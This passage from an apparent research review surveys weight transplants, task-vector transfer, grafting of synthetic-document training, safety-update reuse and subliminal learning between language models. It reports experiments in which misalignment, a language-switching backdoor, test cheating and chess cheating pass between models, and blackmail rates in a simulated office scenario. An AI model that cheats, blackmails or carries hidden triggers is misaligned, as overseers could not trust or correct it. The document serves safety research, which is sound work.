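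Adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. In the DeepSeek pair, the hybrid produced 24 refusals on TwinPrompt with six blocks and 19 with all seven. Similar drops occurred in five of the six searches, but most were small enough to be due to chance. The hybrid with all the MLP weights is the same model whatever order the blocks were added in, yet it refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts in three tests. The researchers also used the same prompts to choose the blocks and to score them, which inflates the best combination's score.

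The Llama pair gives clearer evidence that the blocks interact. Transplanting its eight blocks one at a time restored 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, while transplanting them together restored 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. Refusal in that pair seems to need changes in many layers at once, which fits poorly with the idea that a few layers are responsible for it.

The transplants also copied some of the safety-trained model's mistakes. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B wrongly refused and DeepSeek's model answered. Replacing all the MLP weights restored 61% of the justified refusals, but the hybrid also refused 33 of the harmless prompts. Replacing only six of the seven blocks restored 64% of the justified refusals, and the hybrid refused 23 of the harmless prompts. With the attention weights replaced instead, it refused 2.

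RealSafe-R1-7B began with its partner's weights, so copying one of its matrices into the partner has the same effect as adding the change that safety training made to that matrix. The experiment shows which parts of the safety training's changes produce refusals. In a successor whose other weights are new, copied matrices would also overwrite whatever the successor had learned in the matrices they replaced.

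### Adding the change made by fine-tuning

To keep the successor's own weights, a developer can add only the change that fine-tuning made to the old model:

new tuned model = new base model + (old tuned model − old base model).

Suppose a tiny model has two features, one that equals 1 for harmful requests and one that equals 1 for chemistry questions. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and refuses if the total is above 1.

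| | Weight on "harmful" | Weight on "chemistry" |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Old tuned model | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Difference | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| New base model | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| New base model plus difference | 2.4 | −0.4 |

The new base model doesn't refuse any requests. With the difference added, it refuses a harmful request (score 2.4) and answers a harmless chemistry question (score −0.4).

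Suppose another new model has the same two features in the opposite order, so its weights are 0.1 for chemistry and 0.4 for harm. Adding the difference in the original order gives 2.1 for chemistry and −0.1 for harm. The resulting model refuses every harmless chemistry question and helps with harmful requests. The method works only if each weight has roughly the same function in both models.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The table gives percentage scores on tests of instruction following (IFEval), maths (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and general knowledge (MMLU).

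| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base + difference from 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.0, tuned by Meta | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + difference from 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned by Meta | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

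With no further training, adding the weight difference from fine-tuning to a base model made it follow instructions as well as Meta's own tuned version. Scores on MATH depended closely on which version's fine-tuning was used. Llama 3.1 with the older difference scored 29.9%, almost the same as the older tuned model, while Llama 3.0 with the newer difference scored 44.7%. A successor that receives its predecessor's fine-tuning this way may therefore also get its predecessor's level of skill.

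The method also transferred training in particular languages. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the older chat model on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to the newer one, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The Malagasy score rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, but the newer model had already outperformed the fine-tuned older model in that language.

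To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues took five public checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each on the same maths problems and added the resulting weight changes to the others. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent for two of the receiving checkpoints. Checkpoints are numbered from 1 (earliest) to 5 (latest).

| Receiver | No change added | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | Fine-tuned itself |
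|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

The fine-tuning change from checkpoint 4 improved checkpoint 5 slightly more than its own fine-tuning did, but the changes from checkpoints 1 and 2 destroyed most of its ability. Lin and colleagues infer that transfer works best when two models are "linearly connected", meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. The receiver also has to be capable enough, since none of the first three checkpoints, when given another checkpoint's change, came close to the result of its own fine-tuning. These failures happened within a single training run, so shared ancestry alone doesn't guarantee that a weight difference will transfer.

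Further training can repair a bad transfer. Checkpoint 5 scored 19.6% with the change from checkpoint 1 added. Fine-tuning it on the maths problems raised its score to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning without the added change.

These tests all measure ability or instruction following. The differences between Meta's base and tuned models presumably also include safety training, so counting refusals in the same models would have been an easy test of whether a behavioural property transfers.

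### Grafting beliefs and values

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They study synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers write many documents describing a world or a set of values and train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. Ideally, the model would be trained on these documents late in pre-training, before post-training teaches it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. But every change to the documents would then require repeating post-training, so researchers usually train the finished model on them instead, which can damage it.

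Grafting avoids both problems. The researchers train the base model on the documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the finished model:

grafted model = post-trained model + Δ = base model + Δ + (post-trained model − base model),

where Δ is the change from the documents. Written the second way, the formula imitates a model that read the documents first and then went through post-training. The imitation is exact only if post-training would have changed the weights in the same way after the documents as it did without them.

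The main tests used four planted tendencies, such as unusual concern for animal welfare or a habit of cheating on programming tests. Nutter and colleagues measured four things:

- Belief installation is the probability that the model gives to invented things in the documents being real.
- The reality gap is how much more the model believes in real things than in made-up ones that the documents never mention. When the gap shrinks, the researchers call it reality drift.
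- Decisiveness measures whether the model has coherent preferences. For two items, let P be the estimated probability that the model prefers the first. The score is the average of |2P − 1| over many pairs, so a firm preference with P = 0.9 counts 0.8 and a coin toss counts zero.
- Expression is how clearly the model's answers show the planted tendency, according to another language model.

The table gives averages over the four tendencies on a scale from 0 to 100.

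| Model | Method | Belief installation | Reality gap | Decisiveness | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trained directly | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Unmodified | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained directly | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 74.6 |
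| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 42.5 |

Grafting installed the beliefs at least as strongly as direct training and did much less damage. Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before either procedure, 55% after direct training, and 25% after grafting.

In Llama, however, the grafted model picked up the beliefs in the documents but mostly didn't act on them. It scored 32.1 points lower on expression than the directly trained model. The gap shrank to 2.1 points after a second round of training on conversations, which was meant to teach the model to hide the tendency but included some examples of it. A weight difference can evidently carry knowledge about a tendency without carrying much of the tendency.

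Weaker expression might also explain part of the reduced damage, because Nutter and colleagues find that the two often go together. A separate test with false facts in Qwen3-14B partly addresses this. The researchers stopped direct training when the model believed the facts about as strongly as the grafted model did. Decisiveness was then 33.1 for direct training and 60.1 for grafting, so grafting did less damage at a similar strength of belief. Grafting also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, though with a smaller advantage and only one training run.

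Nutter and colleagues also trained a model in the ideal order, with the animal-welfare documents first and post-training second. The grafted model did not fully match it. Expression was 46 in the ideal-order model, 72 in the grafted model and 29 in a control that never saw the documents. On GSM8K, the ideal-order model scored 92%, the grafted model 65% and the directly trained model 3%.

A developer can train an adapter once and reuse it across many releases built from the same base model. The OLMo-3-32B project published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and Nutter and colleagues trained an animal-welfare adapter at several of them. On the final instruction-following model, the adapter trained before post-training left decisiveness at 63.4, close to the unmodified model's 61.3, while adapters trained at later stages lowered it to between 31.9 and 44.2. The early adapter also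 worked at every later stage without such a drop in decisiveness, including after reinforcement learning for reasoning, but expression was again weaker, at 42.4 compared with 57.0 when the final model was trained directly.

The most direct result on values comes from a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Other researchers had published two versions of it, one trained on documents based on a constitution (a written statement of the values a model should have) and a control trained only on ordinary text. Nutter and colleagues calculated the difference between the two versions' weights from before post-training, then added it to the post-trained control. The table shows the percentage of the time each model resorted to blackmail in a simulated office scenario.

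| Stage | Control | Constitution read before post-training | Control with graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19 | 0 | – |
| After instruction tuning | 37 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 32.5 | 0.2 |

Post-training erased most of the effect of training on the constitution, but the grafted models hardly ever resorted to blackmail. The graft was off by about 30 points as a forecast of what training on the documents earlier would do, but it worked very well as a way of giving a finished model a better tendency. The grafted model also averaged 98 on other alignment tests, against 94 for the constitution model and 93 for the control. The order of the steps seems to explain why the graft worked better, since no later training eroded its effect. Nutter and colleagues did not train the grafted models further, so we don't know how long the effect would last in a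 model that its developers keep updating.

Grafting can transfer bad behaviour too. Fine-tuning a chat model on bad medical advice can make it broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on such advice and added the resulting weight change to its chat version. At normal strength, 0.13% of answers were misaligned, compared with 15.0% when they trained the chat model directly. But when they multiplied the change by three, the rate rose to 15.8% and most answers remained coherent. Training on risky financial advice gave a similar result, with no misaligned answers at normal strength and 12.2% at 2.5 times normal.

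A developer who tested the graft only at normal strength would have concluded it was harmless. Weight differences from a model with unknown flaws therefore also need testing at higher strengths, especially if the developer plans to add several related differences to the same successor.

### Reusable safety updates

Earlier experiments showed that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) try to repair many fine-tuned versions of a model with a single safety update. They deliberately weaken the safety of a copy of a safety-trained model, then train an adapter that makes the copy respond as the original does. They keep the adapter's changes only in layers that react more strongly to harmful inputs than to harmless ones. To repair a fine-tuned version, they add these changes and use a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer,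 which sets the strength of the change.

The tests covered five models, each fine-tuned for four tasks such as sorting news stories. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the safety update lowered it to 28.4%. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. Most of the safety improvement came from the reused weights, and adjusting the strengths added little. In Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on news stories, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark was 50.6% before the update, 35.3% with the unadjusted update and 34.3% after adjustment.

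The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. A second judge, another language model, classified only 80 of 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models as successful attacks, or about 3%. After the repair, it counted 11. The repair lowered the rate under both judges, but the two judges gave very different rates for the models before it. The task scores are also a poor measure of over-refusal, because a request to sort news stories is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

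Adding a safety update carelessly can even make a model less safe. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested simply adding a safety update to models specialised in code, maths and medicine. This cut unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0% in the code model but raised them from 8.3% to 23.3% in the medical one. The paper's own method trains the safety update in a way meant to separate it from other skills, then scales it down where it interferes with the specialised training. This method reduced the medical model's unsafe answers to 0.2%. Like SafeGene, it needs a source model with the same architecture as the model it repairs.

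### Successors with new random weights

A developer who pre-trains a successor from new random weights loses the shared ancestry that these methods depend on. The order of neurons is then one obvious obstacle, as in the toy model. If W holds the weights into a layer and V the weights out of it, and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

V Pᵀ σ(P W x) = V σ(W x),

where σ is the function that each neuron applies to its input. Both sides compute the same thing, so training has no reason to prefer one order over another. Even ten neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

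Re-basin methods look for the order in which one model's neurons best match another's. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani et al., 2025) introduces TransFusion, a version for transformers that needs no data or training. It first pairs whole attention heads, then matches the parts within each pair, because mixing parts of different heads would change what the model computes.

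The researchers tested the method on two separately pre-trained versions of CLIP. They fine-tuned the older version on a task, reordered the resulting weight changes, and added them to the newer version. The table shows the newer model's original accuracy in per cent and each method's gain or loss in percentage points. Git Re-Basin is an earlier reordering method.

| Task | Newer model | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
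|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02 | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42 | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97 | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50 | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |

Plain addition hurt performance on every task. Reordering prevented most of the harm but transferred little of the skill that fine-tuning had given the older model, which had reached more than 95% on the first three tasks. When ten labelled pictures per class were used to set the strength of the change in each layer, reordering's gain on house numbers rose to 10.52 points, while plain addition tuned the same way still lost 15.98.

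Reordering neurons is of limited use because separately trained networks rarely have neurons that match one to one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two CLIP models trained on different data had a high similarity score under CKA, which ignores rotation, but almost no similarity when compared feature by feature. This suggests that the two models arrange images in much the same way but along different axes. A translation between them should therefore rotate the features instead of just reordering them.

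The rotation has to act on both sides of each layer. At every training step, gradient descent changes a layer's weights by

−η × gᵀx,

where x is the list of features entering the layer, g shows how the loss would respond to each of the layer's outputs, and η is the step size. The total change is a sum of such products, so it depends on the axes of both the input and the output. With one rotation for each, the translated change is

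R_out × (old change) × R_inᵀ.

Read from right to left, this expression converts the new model's input to the old model's axes, applies the old change, and converts the result back.

In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) estimated both rotations by running the same images through the two models, which also works when one model is wider than the other. They transferred fine-tuning for eight image tasks to a wider CLIP model trained on different data. That model's average accuracy was 58.8% before the transfer, 66.6% after it, and 90.4% when fine-tuned directly, so the transfer recovered about a quarter of the gain from direct fine-tuning. A random weight change transferred the same way gave 59.0%, so the improvement depended on what the old model had learned.

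Son and colleagues estimate the output rotation from the gradients g instead of the features, and report better results than earlier methods on image and language tasks. Two other papers add variations for separately pre-trained models. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) keeps only the parts of the old change that have the same sign as the new model's gradients, which it estimates from a few labelled examples. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) uses rotations for vision transformers and reports that changes limited to selected matrices or small adapters transferred better than changes to all the weights.

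These papers measure skill at tasks such as recognising house numbers or classifying sentences. Refusals might transfer the same way, since Kim and Han moved a working refusal direction between families of chat models. But those receiving models had already been trained to refuse, and a newly pre-trained successor has not. An experiment could translate the whole difference in weights between an old base model and its safety-trained version, add it to an unrelated base model, and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests. As controls, it would need a random change of the same size and a difference from chat training without any refusals.

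Even if transplanting weights worked, it might not save much for refusals, because safety training takes few resources compared with pre-training. RealSafe-R1-7B needed only about 15,000 safety examples, and a developer who still has them can reuse them on the successor. Moving weights would be more useful for good tendencies that nobody knows how to write training examples for, but those are also the hardest to test for after a transfer.

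## Why do hidden traits pass between models that share starting weights?

Training a student to imitate its teacher tends to change the student in the same direction as the teacher has changed. If both models started from the same weights, that change can have similar effects in both, so the student may acquire the teacher's traits even from data unrelated to them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In experiments, students have acquired preferences, misalignment, part of a backdoor and a tendency to cheat this way. Traits can also pass between models with different starting weights, but the effect is usually much weaker.

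### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model in its system prompt to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except numbers in a strict format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This student named owls as its favourite animal far more often than the original model did.

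The matched control is a student trained on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with cats on Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model named cats as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

The effect varies a lot between traits and models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had each teacher write 30,000 number lists, filtered them, and trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. But when the prompt favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen students named those animals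 less often than the control did. Students from a third model family, Ministral, hardly picked up any trait.

Cloud and colleagues also transferred misalignment. A misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number lists after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

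Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

Students sometimes pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of cat-loving and cat-hating teachers. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*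 (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite. So if a student names an animal more often, that is weak evidence that values pass on accurately.

### One step of imitation

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. In its simplest form, the student has the starting weights θ₀ and the teacher has the weights θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the teacher's change and ε is a small number. Pick any inputs, and let the matrix J record how much each of the student's outputs on them would change if each weight changed slightly. Then

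teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ εJΔ.

The student trains to minimise half the squared difference between these outputs. One gradient step of size η changes its weights by

η × Jᵀ × (teacher's outputs − student's outputs) ≈ ηε JᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ:

Δᵀ(ηε JᵀJΔ) = ηε ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The step points at least partly towards that change unless JΔ = 0, meaning the change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates. The argument holds for any inputs, including number lists or pure noise.

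The proof requires both models to have the same starting weights. Otherwise, the difference in their outputs would come largely from their different starting weights, and a change that produces a trait in one model might do something else in the other, as with transplanted weights.

A student can move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring a particular behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher's weights change by Δ = (2, −1), and some trait depends only on the second weight. The table shows the direction of the student's first step for three choices of training inputs.

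| Training inputs (x₁, x₂) | Student's step is proportional to | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Moves away from the teacher's |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | None |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, −1) | Moves towards the teacher's |

In the first row, the inner product with Δ is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, as the theorem requires, but the second weight moves the wrong way. Varied inputs avoid this problem by revealing more of the teacher's change. This may be why Li and colleagues found that random numbers passed on the preference for cats much better than medical questions did (90.8% against 34.3%).

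If the teacher learned the trait in a single gradient step, Δ points in the direction that most quickly reduces the teacher's own training loss. The student's step never points away from Δ, so it cannot increase that loss, as long as both steps are small. The theorem doesn't cover real training, where teachers and students take thousands of steps and J changes along the way. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that their small digit classifiers learned more from a teacher that had changed more, but only up to a point, beyond which they learned less.

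### Many steps in a digit classifier

Cloud and colleagues also showed subliminal learning in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) used the same set-up to study many training steps. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights, saw only images of random noise, and learned to imitate only the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

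At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed this small shared part from every step, the student imitated the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. The whole effect therefore came from a very slight agreement repeated over many steps.

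In Li and colleagues' version of the experiment, students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%. The learning happened in the inner layers that all the outputs share. Training only those layers gave 73.1% accuracy, while training only the final layer for the extra outputs gave 8.4%.

A model's ordinary outputs may reveal less than these extra ones. Zhang and Chen trained a network on digits and clothing, then taught a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the original network and imitated only the copy's digit outputs on pictures of digits. Convolutional students picked up practically none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected student picked up about 41% of it. So sharing starting weights doesn't guarantee that every flaw will pass on.

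### Steering-vector distillation

The theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, which is added to a layer's output for every input. Adding the same vector every time is equivalent to changing a constant term in that layer, so a steered teacher can be treated as the shared starting weights plus a small change, as in the theorem.

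Blank and colleagues computed this vector from the teacher's features with and without the trait prompt. When they removed it while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. When they added the vector to a teacher without the prompt, the preference did pass to the student through the teacher's numbers.

Fine-tuning shifted the student's average features in a direction close to the teacher's vector, whereas a control student's shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with that vector. Adding the student's shift to the original model produced much of the preference without any training, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference.

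This account helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when added directly to the model, the more strongly the student acquired the preference (correlation 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vectors had no effect on Qwen's choices, and the students did not acquire the preferences.

It also explains how numbers can carry a preference for owls. The vector that makes the model favour owls also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, because of accidental connections in the model's weights. The filter removes any mention of owls but leaves the altered numbers. A student with the same connections can learn to predict those numbers by acquiring the vector, which also makes it favour owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides some support for this. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's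 and student's weights, which should create more accidental connections, made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it when they trained a small adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same and concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of this kind of adapter. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. Adapters therefore aren't necessary, though they seem to make the effect easier to produce.

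Nief and colleagues also found that how often the trait appears can depend on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher made to favor wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tests a successor under only one prompt could easily miss an inherited trait.

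### A new skill, a backdoor and cheating

A prompt can easily make a model favour owls, so the animal experiments don't show whether subliminal learning can pass on anything new. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls* with a skill that no model could already have. They created a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a language model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The teacher predicted the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

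The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed any text that contained digits or words used in the task, and trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the rest. The student reached an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best linear formula, so it had learned part of the network's nonlinear pattern. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

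Dubiński and colleagues also tested letter counting, which the original model could already do a little. Training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student.

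They then searched for a single steering vector that would give the original model the same skills. The table compares the best vectors with the best students.

| Test | Measure | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs | R² | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, every input raised by 0.5 | R² | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | Accuracy (%) | 48.8 | 59.8 |
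| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | Accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 11.1 |

The vector did about as well as the student on ordinary inputs to the random network, but much worse on inputs unlike those in training. This suggests the students learned something more flexible than one vector. However, the researchers added each vector at only one layer and one token, so several vectors in different places might do better.

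A backdoor also transferred in part. The teachers had learned to answer in French when a prompt included a female name, and the students learned only from the teachers' number lists. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers, and never to prompts with male names or no names. These students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities, and training on the numbers alone took 50 times as much data.

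In the last experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model could win only by cheating, then trained students on the teacher's number lists. The students cheated, or tried to, in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. Of the four tests, this one is closest to the kind of flaw a developer would worry about. The result also fits the steering-vector account, because a single vector had made the teacher cheat.

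### Models with different starting weights

Several attempts to pass traits between unrelated models have failed. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed on preferences to students based on the same model but not to students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), reports the effect only when teacher and student have the same "(or behaviourally matched)" base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

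Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models. They used small models that had not been trained to chat, and varied the random initialisation, the pre-training data and its order, the size and the architecture. The table shows how often a student whose teacher favoured a particular animal became more likely than every control student to name it. The last column gives the median gain in the successful runs, in percentage points.

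| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialisation, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different initialisation and text | 37 | 2.5 |
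| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

All of these conditions produced more successful runs than chance would explain, so sharing weights isn't necessary. But transfer was far stronger within the same model. Only the same-model rows meet the theorem's requirement, because fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights, which differ even between models with the same random initialisation. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had made the students worse at predicting text.

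Part of the signal in these small models was how often the biased teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Perhaps different models share some associations between numbers and words, which would let a weaker version of the trait pass between them.

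Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so this trait isn't fully hidden. In one experiment between two sizes of Pythia, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from the smaller model to the larger.

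### Flaws in a trusted teacher

For a developer replacing a trusted model, subliminal learning means that unwanted changes can travel with the wanted ones. Suppose the trusted model's change from the shared start has two parts, Δ = G + F, where G produces its good behaviour and F an unknown flaw. By the derivation above, the student's first step moves along the flaw by an amount proportional to

‖JF‖² + (JG)·(JF).

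The first term pushes the student towards the flaw whenever the flaw affects the imitated outputs at all. The second can strengthen or weaken this push, depending on whether the good and bad changes affect those outputs in similar ways. The flaw may therefore not transfer, but the developer cannot control whether it does, because the loss rewards imitating both the good and bad changes.

If the trusted model has a flaw, a successor that starts from its final weights inherits the flaw directly. A cautious developer might instead return to a checkpoint from before the flaw appeared and train it on text generated by the trusted model. Subliminal learning matters most in this case, because the two models share starting weights and the text could bring the flaw back. Filtering the text may not help if no single passage expresses the flaw.

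Starting the successor from unrelated weights should block much of this transfer, at least when it learns from sampled text. But the developer would then lose the shared starting weights that make weight differences easy to transplant. Traits could also still pass on if the successor learns by imitating the teacher's full output probabilities.

The size of this risk in practice is hard to estimate because the experiments used strong, planted traits and narrow training data, whereas a trusted model's unknown flaw might be weak and its text might make up only a small part of the successor's training data. The experiments also mostly concern neutral or harmful traits, so they provide little evidence that honesty or refusals would transfer this way.

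The training data may show no sign of an inherited trait, so a developer has to look for it in the successor itself. Amjith and colleagues compared a student's weights before and after training and worked out which words the change made more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student without using the training data. But those traits were simple concepts such as "cat" or "purple", and a tendency to cheat or deceive may not match any single word. The *Nature* paper suggests that safety evaluations should also examine where a model and its training data came from. For a successor, this would mean recording which earlier models generated its training data and which of them share its starting weights.

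## Which behaviours survive distillation and which are left behind?

A student that sees only its teacher's outputs tends to pick up traits that affect many of the teacher's answers, even traits that nobody can see in the text. It usually leaves behind abilities that the teacher never shows and behaviours that depend on a rare trigger. Refusals are less clear-cut, because some students became less safe after learning from a safe teacher's refusals. Most of these experiments use students with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most test properties that researchers planted.

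### Suppressed abilities and fresh weights

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a language model, such as knowledge that would help someone make weapons. Unlearning methods fine-tune the model until it stops showing the ability, but a little more fine-tuning usually brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ability can return even when the model's outputs show no sign of it after unlearning.

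In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. To remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. But a student that started from random weights and matched the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

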